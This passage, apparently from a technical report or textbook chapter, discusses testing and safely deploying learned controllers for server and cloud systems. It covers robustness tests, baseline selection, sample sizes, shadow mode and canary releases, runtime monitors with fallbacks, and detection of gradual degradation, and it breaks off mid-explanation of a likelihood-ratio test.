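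Before running the disturbed tests, Khilji and colleagues fixed their nine predictions, the size of each disturbance and the statistical test in a dated document, a practice called pre-registration. Each comparison used 30 pairs of runs in which both controllers faced the same workload, and the analysis accounted for the greater chance of a false result across nine tests. The hand-written controllers were the strongest that came with each system's released code.

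The table shows how much better the learned controller did on average, in each system's own units. A negative number means the hand-written controller did better, as predicted.

| System and measure | Delayed telemetry | Heavy-tailed load | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, slowdown of jobs | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi's controller, cost | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, completion time | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

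Seven of the nine predictions failed. The details do not support the conclusion that learned controllers withstand disturbances better than hand-written ones, although the count alone suggests it.

The threshold rule that comes with Rossi's simulator swings between the fewest and the most copies when its readings are late. Khilji and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which ignores deviations of up to 10% and waits 300 seconds before removing capacity. The learned controller's advantage fell from 965 cost units to 23. Without any disturbance, and under the other two, the autoscaler was cheaper:

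| Condition | Lead over the bundled rule | Lead over the Kubernetes-style autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Delayed telemetry | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed load | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Adversarial noise | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The researchers then tested eight autoscaler settings. The learned controller's lead under delay never exceeded 62 units, and it disappeared whenever the autoscaler's target for processor utilization was 60% or higher.

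Part of DeepRM's large lead over the hand-written rule under delay came from how the test handled impossible actions. The rule often chose an action that was no longer possible by the time it was due to take effect, and the test then replaced it with no action. This happened in 69% of steps. Substituting a sensible action instead cut the lead by 63%.

In its published evaluation, Decima outperformed tuned rules by 21% on a real cluster of 25 machines. The released code contains only a simulator and omits the strongest rule from the original study, so nobody can use it to reproduce the 21% improvement. Decima beat the best rule in the released evaluation by 3.0%. It may still be a good scheduler, since it also beat a stronger rule that Khilji and colleagues wrote, both with and without disturbances.

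### Why the results show neither robustness nor fragility

A learned controller can outperform a baseline under a disturbance either because it still performs well or because the baseline's performance collapses. In the delay tests on Rossi's controller and DeepRM, the advantage came mostly from the baselines collapsing, so these tests are poor evidence that the learned controllers are robust.

The two predictions that came true are equally poor evidence of fragility, because Rossi's controller was already 86 units behind the bundled Kubernetes-style autoscaler before any disturbance. Relative to that autoscaler, it lost another 21 units under heavy-tailed load and 5 under adversarial noise, but gained 55 under delay. These results are too mixed to support a general conclusion.

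Whether Decima beat the hand-written rule also depended on the size of the delay in the test. The main test set the simulator's delay parameter to 1.0, the top of its calibrated range, and Decima won all 30 pairs, by 24% to 40%. At 0.25, the hand-written rule won 24 of the 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Small delays are presumably more common than large ones, so an operator who had tested only at 1.0 would have drawn the wrong conclusion for much of normal operation. Rossi's result also reversed when the controller was frozen. Under delay, the frozen version lost to the bundled rule by 234 units, while the version that kept learning had won by 965.

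The evidence is limited in other ways. Two of the three systems come from overlapping groups of researchers. The simulators leave out competition for shared hardware, brief bursts and the slowest few requests, which matter greatly in production. All the measures are averages or totals, which cannot show whether a controller keeps breaches below 1 window in 1,000.

The study makes a strong case that a test plan should cover several sizes of each disturbance, including small ones, and should name the opponent before anyone sees a result.

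### Choosing the comparator

The learned controller should be compared with a baseline tuned as carefully as operators would tune it if they had no learned controller. The web servers now run at full frequency, but the operators might choose a different setting if they were tuning a baseline. For example, a one-line rule could set each server to finish 25 requests a second more than currently arrive. When 60 requests arrive each second, this rule runs the server at 85% of full frequency, which saves the same 15% as the learned controller if power is proportional to frequency. The operators should test that rule before crediting the saving to learning.

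Comparing a controller only with weak baselines hides how much it could still improve. In Golla and colleagues' three larger systems, the agents trained with separate penalties for each class of task averaged 41% to 76% above the lowest possible cost. They would still have looked strong against the simple rules many studies use, such as sending each task to the shortest queue. A tuned rule that reserves certain servers for certain classes of task outperformed the agents' average in all three systems, and ten times more training did not close the gap in the largest.

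A comparison can also be hard to interpret when the baseline controller costs less but performs worse. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* tested six learning algorithms against a Kubernetes-style autoscaler with a target of 70% processor use. The autoscaler was the cheapest acceptable controller under all six load patterns. Under bursty load, a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had 54% fewer violations than the autoscaler but cost 24% more. Lowering the autoscaler's target would also have reduced violations and raised costs. A fair test would lower the target until both controllers cost the same, then compare their violations.

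The benchmark included five training runs of each algorithm, because chance differences in training can change the ranking. Under bursty load, the five PPO policies averaged 13.7 violations with a standard deviation of 5.6, so the test has to cover the specific policy that operators will install.

### How many windows are enough

If each window breaches with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no breach in n windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5% when p = 0.001. This gives

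n = log(0.05)/log(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula to decide how many times to repeat an action in order to see every outcome with at least a given probability.

One breach raises the number of windows needed to support the claim but does not rule it out. The chance of seeing at most one breach in n windows is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 4,740 windows.

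The shortest test is often a bad choice, because it rejects many good controllers. The last column of the table gives the chance that a controller passes if it breaches the floor in 1 window in 2,000, half the permitted rate.

| Breaches allowed | Windows needed | Chance that this controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

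The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a team picks the first row but restarts the count after every breach until it gets 2,995 consecutive clean windows. A controller that breaches 2 windows in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, has a 0.25% chance of passing a single test without restarts. With restarts, it is certain to pass eventually. This takes about 200,000 windows on average, which is less than a day of operation for a fleet that produces 288,000 windows a day.

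### Correlated windows and rare loads

These figures assume that windows are independent, but real windows are correlated. A server that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded in five minutes. If the correlation between neighbouring windows is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n windows give about as much information about an average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. The tester therefore needs about 5,000 windows instead of 3,000 when ρ = 0.25, and about 27,000 when ρ = 0.8.

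Khilji and colleagues tested Rossi's controller on 30 stretches of workload from a single recording, so neighbouring stretches could be correlated. They found that these correlations were below 0.25. They also repeated the analysis on blocks of five and ten stretches, which keeps neighbours together, and reached the same conclusions.

Servers are also correlated with one another, since they share users, software and time of day. The fleet of 1,000 servers produces 3,000 windows in 15 minutes, but 15 quiet minutes at night don't show how the servers perform at the evening peak. If all servers rose and fell together, those 3,000 windows would count as only three. In that extreme case the test would need 2,995 separate five-minute periods, or more than ten days, and if conditions typically lasted an hour, it would need about 125 days. The time actually required is somewhere between 15 minutes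 and these figures, and operators can estimate it by checking how often servers breach at the same time.

Rare loads cause a different problem, because even a long test may not include them. Suppose the controller breaches the floor in 30% of windows during a sale held one day a year. A ten-day trial has a 97% chance of missing that day, and the fleet would then have about 86,000 breaches on the sale day, when the floor allows 288.

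The remedy is to test rare loads deliberately and weight the results by how common those loads are. Suppose 1 window in 500 is a burst and the overall breach rate may be at most 0.001. If at most 10% of burst windows breach, they contribute 0.0002, which leaves 0.0008 for the rest. Showing each limit with 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence in both, and takes 36 burst windows and 4,610 ordinary ones, all without a breach. Waiting for 36 bursts in live operation would take about 18,000 windows, while a simulator can produce them in one batch. The weights still have to come from real records, and they leave out any kind of load that nobody has thought of.

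### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live measurements and logs the actions it would take while the baseline controller stays in charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this step after simulator tests and before the controller acts on a small share of the system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, outlines a similar plan in which the controller would run first against real control hardware, then in shadow mode, and then on a non-critical part of the plant.

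Shadow mode is good at exposing faults in the connection between a controller and the live system, such as missing readings, wrong units or late responses. For the web servers, it would also show whether the policy always selects full frequency above 75 requests a second. In simulated upgrades of robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found an average of 25 faults per run in shadow mode that isolated tests had missed. Eight were unstable retries, which appeared only with live timing, and 17 violated the system's operating policies.

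Shadow mode cannot measure breaches that the learned controller's own actions would cause, because those actions never happen. The policy is tested only on the short queues that the baseline controller produces. According to the queue model, a server receiving 60 requests a second has on average 1.5 requests waiting or in progress at full frequency, and 2.6 at 83% of full frequency.

Old logs can also lack the situations that a new controller would reach. In a pricing simulation, Rawat found that evaluation from logs ranked policies wrongly when the logs did not cover those situations. Logs from servers that always ran at full frequency are an extreme case, because they contain no data on lower frequencies.

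### From a small share to the whole fleet

The next step, often called a canary release, lets the learned controller act on a few servers. Operators should choose these servers at random and monitor an equal group running the baseline controller over the same days. A comparison with last month would mix the controller's effect with changes in traffic. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when engineers retrain a model because conditions have changed, the same change may have corrupted the data used to train the new version.

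Both groups must also receive the same work. If the load balancer favours servers with short queues, it will send fewer requests to the slower servers under learned control. Those servers then look better than they should, and this advantage disappears at full release, when no faster servers remain to take the extra requests. *ARGOS* (2026), which describes a learned controller for service orchestration, reports that requests entered the system at almost the same pace under all the controllers in its live trial, so differences in service came from the controllers themselves. The trial covered both normal load and overload. One learned controller was left out because it had not beaten a fixed setting in the earlier controlled comparison.

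Where there is only one plant, as in the BCOOLER trials, the controllers have to take turns instead.

A possible plan for the web servers follows. The operators write it down before shadow mode begins.

| Stage | Length | Continue if | Return to the baseline at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on all servers | 14 days | The policy always asked for full frequency above 75 requests a second | Not applicable |
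| 10 servers, beside 10 on the baseline | 28 days | At most 40 breaches in total and 20 on any server | 10 or more breaches in a day |
| 100 servers, beside 100 on the baseline | 28 days | At most 400 breaches in total and 20 on any server | 50 or more breaches in a day |

In the second stage, 10 servers produce 80,640 windows, and the floor would allow breaches in about 81 of them. The limit is set at 40 to allow for correlated breaches. Even if breaches always came in groups of five, a controller breaching at exactly the permitted rate would have about a 2% chance of staying within the limit. With the same grouping, a controller that breached the floor in 1 window in 3,000 would pass about nine times in ten.

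The daily limit protects users during the trial. If breaches were independent, a controller at the permitted rate would have only about a 2% chance of reaching ten breaches in a day at some point in the 28 days. Operators can check this limit every day without weakening the final test, because reaching it can only end the trial early and staying below it does not count as a pass. If servers on the baseline breach on the same day, the learned controller probably isn't the cause, but the breaches still count because the floor is absolute.

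Staged release tests only the conditions that occur during it. In May 2025, Google released a new feature of its cloud software region by region without trouble. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change took place during the release. When one was made on 12 June, requests to many Google services began to fail, according to an incident report quoted by Willison (2025). Google's feature was ordinary software, but a learned controller that has never run during a surge carries the same risk. The operators can create a surge by sending extra traffic to the 10 servers while engineers watch. They should also practise switching back to the baseline controller before the first stage in which the learned one acts, because the stopping rule depends on that switch.

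## Monitoring at run time and falling back

A controller that has passed its staged release still needs supervision. In most designs, the learned controller proposes an action, a monitor checks the action or its results, and a fallback takes over when the check fails. For the web servers, the fallback is the baseline controller.

### Simplex, shields and outcome monitors

The Simplex architecture, published in 1998, combines an unverified controller, a certified one and a rule for switching between them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the usual condition for such a switch. An action may go ahead only if the system will still meet its requirement afterwards and the certified controller could still take over safely. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, because the monitor switches to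 the certified one while a safe takeover is still possible.

A shield replaces individual actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train that must stop before a fixed point. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and brake at 0.8 m/s², and its controller decides once a second. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.25 m, reaches 20.5 m/s and then needs 262.7 m to stop. The shield therefore lets the train accelerate only if at least 283 m of track remain before that point, and otherwise makes it brake.

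The queue condition from the section on proofs, that a web server with q waiting requests must finish at least q − 7 of them in the next tenth of a second, also works as a shield. If the network chooses a setting below (q − 7) × 10% of full frequency, one line of code can raise it to that level. Engineers then don't need to prove that the network obeys the condition, but the argument still depends on the assumed limit on arrivals.

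A shield built on a pessimistic model intervenes too often, so Feng and colleagues let theirs refine its model from measurements. In one version, a train responds to commands more or less strongly than expected, and the shield starts by assuming a cautiously wide range of possible responses. As measurements narrow that range, the shield permits more actions.

Outcome monitors measure a result, such as the share of slow requests, and act when it crosses a limit. They need no model of the system, which makes them the natural choice for a response-time floor, since web traffic is hard to model. But some requests are already slow by the time the monitor reacts.

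### SOL's safeguards

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) combines several kinds of check in a framework for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure used 77 small management programs, called agents, on its servers, and the researchers judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself. A model that learns on the server keeps changing after release, so tests before release cannot cover every version of it.

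SOL runs each agent as two separate loops. One collects data, trains the model and makes predictions, and the other acts on them. If the first stalls, the second can still take a safe action. Developers have to provide these safeguards:

- **Data validation.** The agent discards impossible readings before the model can learn from them.
- **Model assessment.** SOL regularly checks the model's accuracy or another measure of its performance. While the model fails, SOL replaces its predictions with a safe default, but the model keeps learning and can qualify again.
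- **Expiry.** Every prediction has a time limit, after which the acting loop must do without it.
- **Outcome check.** A separate test measures the agent's effect without looking at the model. If the test fails, the agent takes a corrective step and the acting loop pauses until the problem has gone.
- **Clean-up.** Staff can stop the agent and restore the server with one command, even if the agent has crashed and they know nothing about how it works.

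Wang and colleagues built three agents this way. Customers' virtual machines are closed to the cloud provider, so none of the agents could measure customers' response times. Each relied on proxies:

| Agent | What it decides | What it learns from | What its outcome check measures | Corrective step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Processor frequency, every second | Instructions completed per second | Share of processor cycles spent on useful work | Return to normal frequency |
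| SmartHarvest | How many idle cores to lend out, every 25 ms | Processor use, sampled every 50 microseconds | How long customers' virtual cores wait for a physical core | Return all borrowed cores |
| SmartMemory | Which blocks of memory to move to a slower, cheaper tier | Which pages of memory programs have used | Share of memory accesses that go to the slower tier, at most 20% | Move the 100 busiest blocks back |

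The SmartOverclock proxy assumes that a program benefits from a higher frequency if it then completes more instructions per second. Wang and colleagues call this imperfect but adequate for most well-optimized programs.

The SmartOverclock agent waits up to 5 seconds for a fresh prediction because the worst result is some wasted power, while the SmartHarvest agent waits only 100 milliseconds because customers may need their cores back. Wang and colleagues chose most settings like these by experiment.

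### SOL's fault injections

The researchers then broke the agents on purpose, on a single server, and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Injected fault | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of SmartOverclock's readings are impossible | Performance | 17% lower | No loss |
| SmartOverclock's model always picks the top frequency for a program that is waiting for its disk | Power | 268% higher | 18% higher |
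| SmartOverclock's prediction arrives 30 seconds late, just as the work ends | Power | 36% higher | 3% higher |
| SmartHarvest learns from periods when customers were using all their cores | Customers' 99th-percentile latency | Up to 40% higher | Well under 10% higher |
| SmartHarvest's prediction arrives 1 second late, just as demand rises | Customers' 99th-percentile latency | Up to 30% higher | Increase cut by up to a factor of three |
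| SmartMemory faces a program whose memory use keeps changing | Time within the memory target | 66% | 90% |

The two largest improvements concern wasted power, so they are weak evidence about protecting a performance floor. SmartOverclock's fallback lowers the frequency, whereas the web servers' fallback has to raise it. The SmartHarvest and SmartMemory tests are closer to the web servers' problem. They support using safeguards, but SmartMemory still missed its target 10% of the time with all of them on. Although Wang and colleagues designed that test program to be difficult, the web servers' floor allows breaches in only 0.1% of windows.

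The SmartMemory test also shows why an outcome check alone is not enough. With only that check, the agent recovered at once from some sudden violations. But about 800 seconds into the test, the model made poor predictions for several rounds in a row, and the outcome check took minutes to bring memory accesses back within the target. Model assessment prevented this violation by withholding the predictions before the agent acted on them.

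### Guardrails in the operating system

In SOL, each agent's checks belong to that agent. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, argue that this makes it hard to check properties that several learned programs affect together, such as whether all tasks get a fair share of the processor. They propose "guardrails" that developers write as short rules, which a compiler turns into monitors inside the operating system. Each rule has a property, a time to check it (at fixed intervals or whenever a certain function runs) and an action to take if it fails. They list six kinds of property:

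| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | A new kind of workload may mean that the model needs retraining |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Small measurement errors do not change how fast a computer sends data |
| Outputs are legal | A program never receives more memory than exists |
| Decisions are good enough | A learned cache does better than discarding items at random |
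| The model is worth its cost | Running it takes less time than it saves |
| The system stays fair and responsive | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 ms |

The four actions are to report the problem, replace the model with a trusted fallback, retrain it on newer data, and free resources by lowering the priority of other tasks or ending them. Retraining does not help immediately, and a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly, so it needs protection against abuse.

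Saxena and colleagues demonstrate one guardrail on LinnOS, a 2020 system that predicts whether a request to a solid-state disk will be slow. According to the slides for their talk, its model looks at the delays of recent requests and the number still pending. If it predicts a slow response, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another disk that holds the same data. The serious mistake is wrongly predicting a fast response, which sends the request to a slow disk. The guardrail checks once a second whether this has happened to more than 5% of requests, and if so it turns the model off. In the demonstration, the average delay fell after the guardrail acted.

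That is a single graph for one fault, and the published rule doesn't specify how to turn the model back on. The omission matters if the error rate comes from few requests. With ten requests, a single mistake makes the rate 10% and disables the model indefinitely. SOL's approach is better because the model keeps making predictions while the fallback is in control, and those predictions can be used to check whether it has recovered.

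No one seems to have fully built a successor to the guardrails by late 2026. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by the research project behind the guardrails, describes new work on training with verifiers, including Canopy, but still refers to the 2025 paper for run-time monitors. Other researchers cite the guardrails as related work.

Linux has some of the same mechanisms, developed separately. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, operators can load their own program for deciding which task runs on which processor. If that program causes an error or leaves a ready task waiting too long, the kernel removes it and restores the default scheduler. *AKTS* (2026) uses this mechanism to switch between several scheduling policies, each identified by a number. When the researchers deliberately supplied a number that matched no policy, all 60,217 calls fell back to Linux's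 standard choice and every program finished.

Linux also has a general system of run-time monitors, but *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) notes that these respond to a violation only by writing a log message or halting the machine.

*HELIOS* (2026) applies a similar filter to programs that place services across several clouds. Even if the placement program crashes or is hostile, the filter guarantees that only a limited share of services move in one step and that premium services never run on "spot" capacity, which a cloud provider can take back at short notice. These mechanisms catch crashes, stalls and illegal actions, but they don't measure whether users are getting the service they were promised.

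### Setting the trigger for the web servers

The web servers' monitor has to count slow requests during each 5-minute window and switch to full frequency while a few more slow requests are still allowed, because a check at the end of the window would detect every breach too late. At 60 requests a second, a window contains 18,000 requests, of which 180 may be slow.

A shield can prevent most backlogs by keeping a server's capacity at or above the number of requests that arrived in the last second. But if the load reading sticks at 50 while 60 requests arrive each second, the shield permits half frequency, at which the server finishes only 50 requests a second. Ignoring random variation, every request it finishes after the first 1.2 seconds takes longer than 200 ms.

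Let K be the number of slow requests at which the monitor switches to full frequency, and suppose it checks the count once a second. The total for the window then consists of:

- K slow requests that set off the trigger
- up to 50 more before the next check
- 0.5K + 25 more while the server clears its backlog at full frequency
- about 5 in the rest of the window, at the usual rate for full frequency.

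The sum is 1.5K + 80, so K can be at most 66. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the second item falls to 5 and the third to 0.5K + 2.5, so K can be at most 111.

A higher trigger also causes fewer false alarms. Suppose that in the trial, 8% of windows reached 66 slow requests without any fault and 1% reached 111. If a fraction r of the windows under the learned controller trip the trigger, and each trip keeps the server at full frequency for h windows, the server spends rh/(1 + rh) of its time on the fallback. The table assumes h = 12, which is one hour.

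| Monitor checks | Trigger | Windows that trip it | Time on the fallback | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 66 | 8% | 49% | 7.7% |
| Ten times a second | 111 | 1% | 11% | 13.4% |

Without false alarms, the controller would save 15%. The slower monitor therefore wastes about half of that saving without protecting users any better.

A shorter stay on the fallback preserves more of the saving. If a server returned to the learned controller after one window, the saving would be 13.9% even with the lower trigger. But a stuck reading would then trip the trigger again in almost every window. The operators could start with a stay of one window and extend it to an hour after a second alarm. After a third alarm in one day, they could leave the server on the baseline until an engineer has looked at it.

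The monitor should count a request as slow once it has waited 200 ms, even if the server has not finished it. Suppose there were no shield and the controller cut the frequency to a fifth of full. The server would finish only 20 requests a second while the backlog grew by 40 a second, so a count of finished requests would rise slowly. If the monitor used that count, checked it once a second and triggered at 66 slow requests, about 500 requests would be slow by the time the server recovered. The load balancer is a good place to count because its timings do not depend on the server or on the load reading that the controller uses.

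These trigger values apply only to a load of 60 requests a second, so the operators would have to repeat the calculation for other loads and test the result by injecting faults. To detect declines too gradual to reach the trigger, they need the sequential tests in the next section.

### When the fallback does not restore service

A fallback starts from whatever state the learned controller leaves behind. Suppose a server has accumulated 600 waiting requests before it switches to full frequency. With 60 more arriving each second, it needs 15 seconds to clear the backlog. By then about 1,470 requests, or 8% of the window, have been slow, so the floor is breached even though the fallback worked correctly. If no earlier requests in the window were slow, the largest backlog from which the server can still meet the floor at full frequency is about 80 requests. A Simplex-style monitor would switch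 before the queue reached that length.

If users whose requests are slow click again, arrivals could double to 120 a second. The server can finish only 100 a second, so the backlog would keep growing even at full frequency. Brooker (2021) describes how such a state can persist after its cause has gone, with the system working at full speed on requests that users have already given up on. The fallback then needs a way to reduce the load, such as discarding abandoned requests or having the load balancer stop sending requests to the server until its queue is empty.

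*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this type on real machines, where several automatic tuners adjusted Linux settings while programs were running. On Xapian, a search engine, the conventional tuners drove the system into a state dominated by long queues and could not get it out during the session. This does not cleanly test a fallback, because those tuners kept trying new settings. In one run with Memcached, an in-memory data store, the delay exceeded by 1% of requests rose from 1.4 to 68 ms but fell to 1.8 ms after the settings improved.

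In the same run, monitoring only throughput would have missed a tenfold increase in that delay. At one point the delay was 15 ms, while Memcached still handled 498,000 requests a second, almost its normal rate. Checking each setting separately would not have prevented the worst delays either, because each value in several of the harmful combinations was permitted on its own.

Fallbacks that seldom run can also contain unnoticed faults. AWS's *avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, which draws on failures at Amazon, warns that a bad fallback strategy may take years to cause trouble. The web servers initially face less of this risk because their fallback is the controller that operators use today. Operators can keep it reliable by permanently leaving a small held-out group of servers on it.

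The fallback also needs the resources it had before. If all 1,000 servers return to full frequency at once, their power use rises by 45 kW. Operators who have used the saved power to install 150 more servers, at 300 W each, no longer have that 45 kW available. Operators must either keep the saved power in reserve or decide in advance which machines to switch off.

### Monitors that set one another off

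Saxena and colleagues identify another problem but don't solve it. When several monitors check different properties, correcting one violation can cause another. Suppose a rack of web servers also has a power limit. The latency monitor raises the frequency, which pushes the rack over its limit, so the power monitor lowers the frequency, which slows requests. The system can keep alternating between the two violations.

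Monitors on separate machines can also interact. When the load balancer withdraws a server, the others take over that server's traffic. If it withdrew 200 of the 1,000 web servers, the load on each of the rest would rise from 60 to 75 requests a second, the highest load at which the floor applies. With about 225 withdrawn, the load would exceed 77 requests a second, and the remaining servers would breach the limit even at full frequency. Their monitors would then trigger more withdrawals, and the whole service could fail.

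A single program can resolve conflicts between monitors by making the final decision according to a fixed order of priority. The power limit could come first, because exceeding it might cut power to the whole rack, and the program could shed traffic when no frequency satisfies both limits. Withdrawals need a cap for the entire fleet. Operators should also test the monitors together, because each may pass its own test and still take part in such a loop.

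### Retraining the controller behind the monitor

Engineers may retrain a controller often, and repeating every proof and test each time is expensive. It would be easier to base the safety argument on the monitor and fallback, which stay the same. Wan and colleagues prove that this can work. Under their assumptions, the chance of any violation during a run is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the system's state is ever wrong, εₜ is the chance that at step t the monitor permits an action that its estimate does not justify, and η is the chance that the design-time argument about the system and its fallback fails. No term depends on the controller, so the limit holds even if someone replaces the controller with a hostile one mid-run. If the monitor applies fixed rules with no randomness, every εₜ can be zero. With Γ = 0.001 and η = 0.002, the chance of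 a violation is then at most 0.3%.

The result is purely theoretical, and it fails if the design breaks certain conditions. A common mistake is to test each proposed action separately and let the controller try again after a rejection. Suppose the test accepts 5% of dangerous actions. If its errors are independent and the controller proposes ten dangerous actions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%. A retrained controller that makes more proposals is therefore more dangerous, even if the monitor is unchanged.

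BCOOLER's filter is vulnerable to this problem because it tests each of its many candidate settings separately. The errors in these tests are certainly not independent, so the formula does not give the filter's actual risk. A monitor can avoid the problem by first computing the set of actions that are safe in every state consistent with its measurements, then accepting only actions from that set. The risk then does not increase with the number of actions the controller proposes.

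The argument also fails if the controller can bypass the monitor, even occasionally. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence allows this, because a bad controller can report high confidence every time.

The monitor's estimates can also depend on the old controller. Wan and colleagues point out that some statistical methods are calibrated on one controller's behaviour, and their error rates may not hold for another. A monitor based on the processor-utilization proxy discussed earlier would fail this way, because that proxy held only at full frequency.

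Some failures come from the measurements, and no monitor can avoid them. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another that looks similar. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits the action in the dangerous state, β the chance that it refuses it in the safe state, and δ a measure of how well the monitor can tell the states apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ is at least 1. With δ = 0.1, a monitor that permits the dangerous action at most 1% of the time must refuse the safe one at least 89% of the time.

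If a web server logs only finished requests, its log can look the same when traffic is light and when the server hangs, with few requests and none of them slow. Lowering the processor frequency is safe in the first case but harmful in the second, and a monitor that relies on this log alone cannot distinguish them. The operators can add another measurement, such as the load balancer's count of unanswered requests, or keep the processor at full frequency in both cases and give up the energy saving.

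For the web servers, the claim that assurance survives retraining is only partly true. The trigger calculation uses the load, the lowest capacity the shield permits and the time between checks, so it also applies to a retrained policy. But it assumes a steady load, and η cannot be made small when nobody can limit how many requests arrive. A new policy may also trip the trigger more often. Wan and colleagues treat this as a loss of performance that leaves safety intact, but the controller exists to save power. After each retraining, operators can keep the shield, the trigger and the fallback, but they should repeat the staged release to measure the new policy's breaches and savings.

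## Detecting slow or partial degradation

The monitor in the previous section restarts its count of slow requests in every window, so it can stop one bad window from getting worse but cannot detect that a server's breaches are becoming more frequent. Silent degradation is a loss of performance that triggers no existing alarm, and finding it takes evidence collected over days or weeks.

### Why a loss stays silent

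The loss may affect only a few machines. Suppose each of 1,000 web servers breaches the floor in 0.1% of its windows, the most the fleet's limit allows, and the rate on 10 of them rises to 0.5% because dust has blocked their fans. The fleet's expected total rises from 288 breaches a day to about 300, but chance alone moves the daily total up or down by about 17. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same problem in monitors that score a chatbot's answers. When quality fell slightly on a single topic, a test on all topics together never detected the drop, but separate tests for each topic did.

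The loss may also grow slowly. If the share of slow requests increases by 1% of its value every day, it doubles in 70 days. An alarm that compares each day's share with the average of the previous ten days would never measure a rise of more than about 6%.

Sometimes the proxy metric stays normal while real performance falls. Operators can correct for this with a small sample of trusted measurements, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does in its monitors. Suppose the server logs show 0.52% slow requests overall. In a random sample of requests, the logs show 0.50% but users' browsers show 0.90%. Adding the 0.40-point gap to the overall figure gives an estimate of 0.92%.

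The controller's own actions can also hide the loss. In the queue model, a server that runs at 83% of full frequency and receives 60 requests a second answers 1% of them slowly. If the delays drive some users away and the load drops to 55 requests a second, the slow share falls to 0.37%. The controller may respond to this apparent improvement by lowering the frequency further.

Finally, there may be no current baseline data to compare with, because once all 1,000 servers run the learned controller, the only records of the baseline come from older traffic and older software.

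### What a held-out group costs

A held-out group is a share of machines that operators permanently keep on the baseline controller. Each web server in the group uses 45 W more than it would under the learned controller. The table assumes that slow shares on comparable servers differ by about 0.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) on any one day. The last column shows the smallest fleet-wide difference that a single day's comparison would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

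| Servers held out | Saving lost | Energy per year | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4 MWh | 0.09 points |
| 50 | 5% | 20 MWh | 0.04 points |
| 100 | 10% | 39 MWh | 0.03 points |
| 500 | 50% | 197 MWh | 0.02 points |

Ten servers would be enough to enforce a relative floor of 0.2 points. Returns diminish quickly as the held-out group grows. Holding out 500 servers instead of 100 makes the detectable difference only about 40% smaller.

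The two groups must run on comparable machines. Meta ran millions of experiments to find out which machine differences distort such comparisons. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that two machines vary about as little as one machine does between runs if they have the same instance type, processor architecture, kernel version and data-centre region, and turbo mode is switched off. The make and speed of the memory matter less. The web servers' operators can meet all of these conditions except switching off turbo mode, because the controller works by changing the processor's frequency.

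They can reduce the remaining differences by choosing new held-out servers at random every month, so that each machine eventually runs under both controllers. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns of 10% or less can be detected even on noisy cloud machines when both versions run on the same machines in random order.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. The learned controller is slower than full frequency by design, so a test for any difference would always raise an alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes alarms for models that keep adapting after release. These alarms go off only when the loss exceeds a preset limit.

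A held-out group does not help much in detecting the ten dusty servers, because they barely change the average for the servers under learned control. Operators therefore also have to test each server separately.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be run once, on a fixed amount of data. If operators run such a test on each new day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Li repeated a common test on the most recent data after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

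Some well-known drift detectors have the same weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that one of them, ADWIN, limits the chance of a false alarm within each stretch of data it examines, but the number of stretches grows for as long as it runs.

Continuous monitoring needs a stronger guarantee, which *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines as a limit α on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Operators can then check the result as often as they like and stop at any time.

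### The likelihood ratio as a fair bet

One way to get this guarantee is to multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose a healthy server breaches in 0.1% of windows and a degraded one in 0.5%. The test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every window:

- After a breach, it multiplies the score by 0.005/0.001 = 5.
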